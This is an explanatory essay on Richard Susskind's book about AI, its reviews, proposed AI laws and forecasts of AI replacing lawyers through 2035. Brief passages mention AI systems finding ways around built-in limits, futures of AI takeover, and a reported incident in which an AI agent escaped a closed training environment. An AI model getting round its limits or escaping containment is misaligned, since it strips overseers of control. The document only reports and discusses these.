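Susskind wants experts from many fields to work on these risks. He told Marr that "this is our Apollo mission" and called for the best economists, sociologists, lawyers and policymakers. Technologists, he said, probably have minimal experience of ethical reasoning or making law. According to Mlčáková, he also wants people to decide what they want from AI before looking for the most effective way to get it.

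His method for doing this, what-if-AGI thinking, is to imagine that AGI already exists and ask what rules people would need, who would share in the wealth, what jobs would remain, and how to protect people's rights. Some of the answers are useful even if AGI never arrives. A government that asks how people would live without wages might improve its support for those who lose their jobs to much weaker systems. Other preparations, such as replacing wages with a state income for everybody, would be very expensive to make for an event that did not happen.

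He also proposes building ethical and legal limits into AI systems. This extends the idea of embedded legal knowledge from his 2008 book, which he still illustrates with the card game Patience. The analogy works for rules a programmer can state exactly, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum. It works less well for a rule against causing harm, because a general-purpose system will meet situations its designers never listed. Unlike a card game, an AI system may also find ways around its limits, and rival companies may sell systems without them.

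Susskind is wary of regulation even though he wants more control over AI. Mlčáková reports warnings against rushing to regulate, using the word "regulation" loosely, writing rules that are too narrow or too broad, and limiting the debate to what is technically possible today. Cross highlights the danger of regulating today's technology instead of what is coming. The EU's AI Act, which the book discusses, may contain an example. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. If a developer found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, that model would fall below the threshold.

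Janet Abbate complains in a hostile review that Susskind treats regulation "with deep ambivalence" although it is the only form of human oversight he seriously considers. *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (Naughton, 2026) quotes the passage approvingly. The complaint has some force, because a legislator cannot work out what to write from warnings against both narrow and broad rules. Gibb also notes that Susskind does not say where to draw the line on copyright. By 2026 Susskind was complaining that governments were too slow and were making mostly national rules for a global problem. He can consistently think that governments are hasty about chatbots and slow about AGI, but he has said much more about what they should consider than what they should enact.

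### At least a decade to decide

In the last chapter, Susskind describes four possible futures for humans and AI. AI could take over completely, humans could merge with it, or the two could stay physically separate in a joint venture with AI as the dominant partner. People could also shut AI down, but Mlčáková says Susskind does not consider this feasible. Gibb reports that Susskind wants people to "shout loudly" for humanity's continued future.

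None of the four is a future in which people limit AI's development to a level they can control, though Susskind seems to want something like that. Another reader on Goodreads quotes him calling for international rules to "contain our systems" and prevent a merger or takeover. It is unclear how long he thinks such containment could last.

Susskind guesses that people have "at least a decade to decide what we want for humanity" and to act on the decision, through national and international law if necessary. The Critic changes the meaning by saying that the genie will stay half out of the bottle for only about another decade. Counting from 2025, Susskind's wording puts the end of this period in 2035 or later, whereas The Critic's puts it around 2035.

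Even the shorter version is hard to reconcile with his advice to plan for AGI from 2030. He could reply that AGI would not immediately take control away from people, so they could still make laws after it arrived. But if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, they might not have long to do so. A cautious planner who followed Susskind's own reasoning about AGI would assume that less than a decade remains.

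By December 2026, legislators had begun to propose laws of the kind Susskind wants. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal testing body require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

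A limit on capabilities avoids one of Susskind's objections, since it could apply to systems built by methods nobody has invented yet. The timing is less reassuring, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait. Even if the act became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, halfway to the start of 2030. The delay would take up a much smaller part of a period ending in 2035. Governments can move faster. A White House body called the SI Force, for example, has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

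In *People must remain in control of the future*, released on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal is closer to the containment missing from Susskind's four futures than to any of the four.

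Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is much the same decision that Susskind thinks people have a decade to make. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This suits today's language models but could miss a dangerous system that works differently. The proposal also comes from a company with a large stake in the rules, though Constantin reports that OpenAI had already accepted some disruption to its work. By its own account, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent got out of a closed training environment.

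## Reviews, new forecasts and the evidence, March 2025 to December 2026

Most reviewers of *How to Think About AI* praised its clarity. Cross gave it four stars out of five and thought it might be Susskind's best book so far for general readers. Lyu, a physicist, called it "clear, original, and deeply important" but checked none of its technical claims. A reviewer for the newspaper The JC (2025) found it clear and "rather terrifying", and opened the review with a paragraph of praise written by ChatGPT. The Critic's review reversed the book's central distinction, saying that Chomsky judges AI by its outcomes and Kissinger by its processes.

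Botsford found the book "darker around the edges" than Susskind's earlier ones and asked where "Reassuring Richard" had gone. Susskind admits in the chapter on risk that the problems AI might cause sometimes scare him.

Several reviewers wanted firmer proposals. Gibb noted that Susskind expects driverless vehicles to have "colossal consequences" for a tenth of the labour force but does not say what to do about the lost jobs. LLRX saw this habit as a strength and described the book as one of questions, not answers. Mlčáková complained that Susskind pushes his own opinions throughout and repeats himself, but still recommended the book. These complaints are compatible, because Susskind gives many opinions about how other people think but offers few solutions.

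Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, wrote the harshest review, published in *Metascience* in 2026. She finds the book "full of contradictions" because Susskind both admires and distrusts the technology industry, and knows AI's faults but accepts the promise that it will save humanity. Neither pair is really a contradiction, since people can admire what a company builds without trusting it with power. Abbate also says that Susskind never urges readers to think about designing AI differently, but he proposes building ethical and legal limits into the systems. Naughton, who called the book a "glib survey", sent the last paragraph of Abbate's review to an academic mailing list.

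Her complaint that he imagines AI only under the control of "giant, unaccountable corporations" is harder to answer. Susskind takes his dates for AGI largely from the leaders of those corporations, and he relied on them openly in a newspaper article the month the book came out.

### The forecasts after publication

The Times published the article on 27 March 2025 under the headline "Artificial Intelligence could replace traditional lawyers by 2035". According to the Law Gazette, it opens with the forecast that "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035" if most AI companies' leaders are right about how fast the technology will advance.

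This forecast is conditional on AI advancing as fast as AI leaders expect. It fails only if AI does advance that fast and traditional lawyers still have plenty to do. If 2035 ends without AGI and solicitors are as busy as ever, Susskind will not have been wrong, because the AI leaders' timetable will not have been met.

The forecast also leaves little time for adoption. The leaders are estimating when somebody will build AGI, but lawyers' work depends on when clients, firms and courts start using it. If AGI arrived in 2034, those groups would have about a year to adopt it.

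Susskind made much the same point ten weeks later. On a podcast in June 2025, he told the American Arbitration Association that AI was advancing exponentially but that its adoption was "a far more jagged affair". He said newcomers to the field who predicted that the legal profession would last only 18 more months were confusing the advance of technology with its adoption. His own forecast for 2035 is open to a milder version of the same criticism.

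*Legal AI won't replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025), a reply to the Times article from LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, calls the headline's claim "mostly nonsense". It argues that lawyers' behaviour is the bottleneck and that AI will not fully replace them "in this decade". Susskind had not said it would, and a profession could get through 2029 intact and still lose most of its traditional work by 2035.

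On the podcast, Susskind also said he believed generative AI would become "entirely reliable" by 2030, and that this alone would fundamentally change the need for junior and senior lawyers. He thought people were overstating how much would happen in the next two or three years, and expected legal services to be transformed in the 2030s. He told lawyers the challenge was "deeply important" but not urgent.

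Susskind's most recent forecast dates from September 2026 and appears in *The Future of Law* (Susskind, 2026), which reprints the 1996 text unaltered with new commentary. Legal Futures quotes the introduction, where he makes what he calls a concrete prediction. He expects generative AI to be "reliable for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s, and most systems to "no longer require human supervision". He allows that new techniques may have replaced today's by then, so the prediction does not depend on anyone fixing the current ones.

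Susskind's date for reliability has therefore moved from 2030 to the early 2030s in a little over a year, and his standard has dropped from "entirely reliable" to reliable for most purposes. The earlier forecast was a remark in conversation, and he may just have been more careful in print. The new version still makes a demanding claim about supervision. A drafting system that gets 99 contracts in 100 right is reliable for most purposes, but a firm that sends out 1,000 contracts a year would still want somebody to find the ten bad ones.

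Susskind gives no date for some of his other predictions in the introduction. He writes that clients might still seek out the finest lawyers in critical situations, but that traditional practice would otherwise have limited scope. He expects even family law to change, with help from "affective computing", systems that detect human emotions and express something like them.

### Why Nick Abrahams expects more work for lawyers

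In the Law Gazette in 2025, Nick Abrahams, who co-leads the digital transformation practice at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, answered the Times article. He begins with Susskind's record, writing that nearly 17 years after *The End of Lawyers?* there were more lawyers than ever.

Abrahams argues that useful technologies often spread slowly because they are expensive, hard to install and difficult to fit into existing rules and habits. On the podcast, Susskind did not mention Abrahams but conceded this point for the next few years. The two differ over the 2030s, when cost could encourage adoption instead. In his speech *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the Master of the Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos, says AI will be able to deliver, or help deliver, justice outcomes in a tiny fraction of the time people need. He thinks economics "may well eventually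 dictate" its adoption. A court system with a long backlog and little money might not be able to avoid using AI indefinitely.

Abrahams also expects cheaper law to create more work. He cites the Jevons paradox, in which total demand for something rises when it becomes cheaper. Mobile data, for example, costs far less than it once did, but phone bills have not fallen to match because people use so much more data. Abrahams co-founded Lawpath, an online legal service with more than 500,000 clients, and says many of them would probably have gone without legal help at traditional prices.

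Whether this helps lawyers depends on how much of the work on each case they still do. If AI cut a lawyer's work on a tenancy dispute from ten hours to two, lawyers would stay equally busy with five times as many disputes, but if AI did all the work, no increase in disputes would help them. Susskind expects people to handle much of this work without a lawyer, so he can agree that demand for legal help will rise sharply and still expect lawyers to have less to do.

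Lawpath's experience is some evidence against Susskind. Abrahams says the company struggled to sell a service in which customers dealt only with a machine, and succeeded once it added advice and oversight from human lawyers. But those customers were judging the machines available at the time, and might feel differently about one with a long record of being right.

AI may also produce more disputes. The US Treasury expected about 200 public submissions on a cryptocurrency rule but received more than 120,000 after campaigners released an AI tool for generating them. Abrahams also mentions Garfield AI, a newly approved law firm that would send letters demanding payment for £2 each. He argues that responding to all these grievances will create more work for lawyers. But the recipients can use AI too, and a company with 5,000 machine-written complaints will probably look for software to sort them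 before it hires lawyers to read them. Abrahams is more convincing about the disputes that remain, because people often refuse to settle even when the facts and the law are clear.

His best-known example is the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Abrahams reports that the number of US radiologists has instead grown by 1.4 percent a year, or about 13 percent over nine years. Radiologists now use AI tools in their work.

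Hinton understood the technology as well as anyone and was still wrong about radiologists. Likewise, the leaders of AI companies could be right about the speed of progress even if Susskind is wrong about lawyers. Radiologists have not yet faced a machine that can match them at every cognitive task, however, so their case does not show what would happen if they did.

### Eighteen months or twenty years

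Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI could fully automate legal work within 18 months, much sooner than Susskind forecasts, according to Robbie (2026). Robbie reported the reaction on 17 March, so Suleyman's 18 months would end no later than September 2027. Many lawyers replied that the core of their work was far beyond any machine, and the article's headline includes the phrase "autocomplete on steroids". Susskind would call the lawyers' reply process-thinking, though on timing he is closer to the sceptics than to Suleyman.

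The 18 months forecast by the newcomers Susskind criticised in June 2025 end in December 2026, and the legal profession is still at work. Suleyman's forecast may be harder to judge because he used the word "could". If AI is able to do all legal work by September 2027 but few clients use it that way, he can say he was right about the technology. Susskind's Times forecast would then look stronger, since clients and courts would have about eight years to adopt the technology before the end of 2035.

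Vos gave a slower timetable in an April 2026 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026). He expects machines to decide many disputes within 15 to 20 years, or between 2041 and 2046, but does not expect the end of lawyers or judges. He says the programs will be as reliable as human judges "if they are not already", so he does not think accuracy will be the obstacle. The law may be an obstacle, however. He cites a data protection rule that gives people a right not to face legally significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Better AI models would not remove this restriction, though legislators could.

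### Lord Sales and the human in the loop

Lord Sales, unlike Susskind, wants skilled lawyers to keep supervising AI. In his November 2026 speech, reported by Hilborne, he explained how junior lawyers develop the judgement this requires. They read 50 cases and learn which ones matter, or draft a note and watch a more experienced colleague criticise it in detail. A firm that gives this work to AI may raise its productivity this year but fail to develop its people for the next ten years. Judges could lose their skills in the same way if machines did their research and writing.

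Training a few lawyers without AI, as he proposes, would cost much more per lawyer. Susskind thinks a human supervisor would probably make the results worse. A hypothetical example shows how either of them could be right.

Suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 documents. A lawyer checks the documents, corrects 15 mistakes and introduces 5 new ones, which leaves 10, half as many as before. If a better system makes only 4 mistakes, and the same lawyer corrects 3 but again introduces 5, 6 remain, and the documents would have been better without the lawyer. A more skilled lawyer who also corrected 3 but introduced only 1 would leave 2. As AI improves, fewer people will be good enough to improve on its work, which supports Susskind's prediction. But the example also supports Sales's case for training a few people very well.

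Despite his warnings, Sales is open to AI judges in some cases. He thinks parties could agree to let AI decide certain disputes, and that AI might make the first decision in planning, regulatory or welfare cases if a human court could review it. He also names low-value civil disputes as an obvious field for experiments. He regards serious criminal cases as very different, and Susskind also allows that criminal law may be an exception.

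### Jobs, adoption and reliability at the end of 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of lawyers' jobs will grow by 5 percent in the decade to 2035, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026). This is the opposite direction from Susskind's Times forecast, which also runs to 2035. *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* also says that AI is affecting paralegals most.

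The Bureau's projection cannot refute Susskind's forecast, because it is also a forecast. The two also measure different things. A lawyer who spent 2035 maintaining a system that drafts leases might still count as a lawyer in the Bureau's figures, but would not be doing the traditional work that Susskind expects to disappear.

Lawyers' own use of AI supports Susskind's view that adoption lags behind the technology. The American Bar Association's *Legal Industry Report 2025* found that 31 percent of legal professionals personally used generative AI at work, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Use may have grown since then.

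Adoption within the law is uneven. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports the British minister Sarah Sackman's warning against a two-tier system, with City law firms at the cutting edge of AI and courts "stuck in the analogue age". By October 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had authorised two technology-only law firms. The founder of the second, who competes with other law firms, calls their use of generative AI a "systemic risk" to the sector in Legal Futures' *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector* (2026). The small number of technology-only firms fits Susskind's prediction that the transformation would not come in the next two or three years.

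Surveys of lawyers could miss the change Susskind cares about most, because they don't count the tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice at home, or the work a solicitor lost because the tenant never called. Some officials at the Law Society of England and Wales once wanted to stop Susskind speaking in public, but the Society now makes a prediction close to his. Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*, reports the Society's view that AI agents could spot a person's legal problem before the person does and pursue it on their behalf.

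People who rely on such an agent have no lawyer to catch its mistakes. In the introduction that Legal Futures quotes, Susskind accepts that people are right to use today's generative AI with caution, so his forecast of reliable systems depends on further improvement.

The table below lists the main forecasts, with "the early 2030s" treated as ending in 2033. Where a forecaster gave no test, the table includes a suggested one.

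| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | What would count as right or wrong | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind, March 2025 | Plan for AGI to arrive between 2030 and 2035 | End of 2035 | The date is right if AI matches people across all cognitive tasks in that period. The advice to plan could be sound either way. | Open |
| Susskind, March 2025 | People have at least a decade to decide what they want for humanity | March 2035 or later | Wrong if people lose the power to decide before March 2035 | Open |
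| Susskind, March 2025 | Little work left for traditional lawyers, if AI leaders are right about the speed of progress | 2035 | Wrong if AI keeps to the leaders' timetable and traditional lawyers still have plenty of work. Untested if AI is late. | Open |
| Susskind, June 2025 | Generative AI becomes entirely reliable | 2030 | Wrong if leading systems still invent facts | Not yet true, and he has since given a later date and a lower standard |
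| Susskind, June 2025 | No transformation of law for two or three years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Wrong if clients move a large share of lawyers' work to AI sooner | Holding after 18 months |
| Susskind, June 2025 | Legal services are transformed in the 2030s | End of 2039 | Right if people and organisations routinely handle legal matters with AI and no lawyer | Open |
| Abrahams, 2025 | Lawyers who embrace AI are in greater demand than ever | None given | Wrong if demand for these lawyers falls as AI makes legal help cheaper | Open |
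| Suleyman, early 2026 | AI could fully automate legal work within 18 months | September 2027 at the latest | Wrong if AI still cannot do substantial parts of legal work | Open, with nine months left at most |
| Vos, April 2026 | Machines decide many disputes within 15 to 20 years | 2041 to 2046 | Wrong if human judges still decide nearly all disputes | Open |
| Susskind, September 2026 | Generative AI is reliable for most practical purposes, and most systems need no human supervision | End of 2033 | Right if AI alone does at least as well as AI with a lawyer checking it, on most kinds of legal work | Open |
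| US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported October 2026 | Lawyers' jobs grow by 5 percent | 2035 | The Bureau's own count of lawyers will settle it | Open |
| Sales, November 2026 | A smaller, better-trained group of lawyers and judges may supervise AI | None given | Right if lawyer numbers fall and the remaining lawyers' checks still improve the results | Open |
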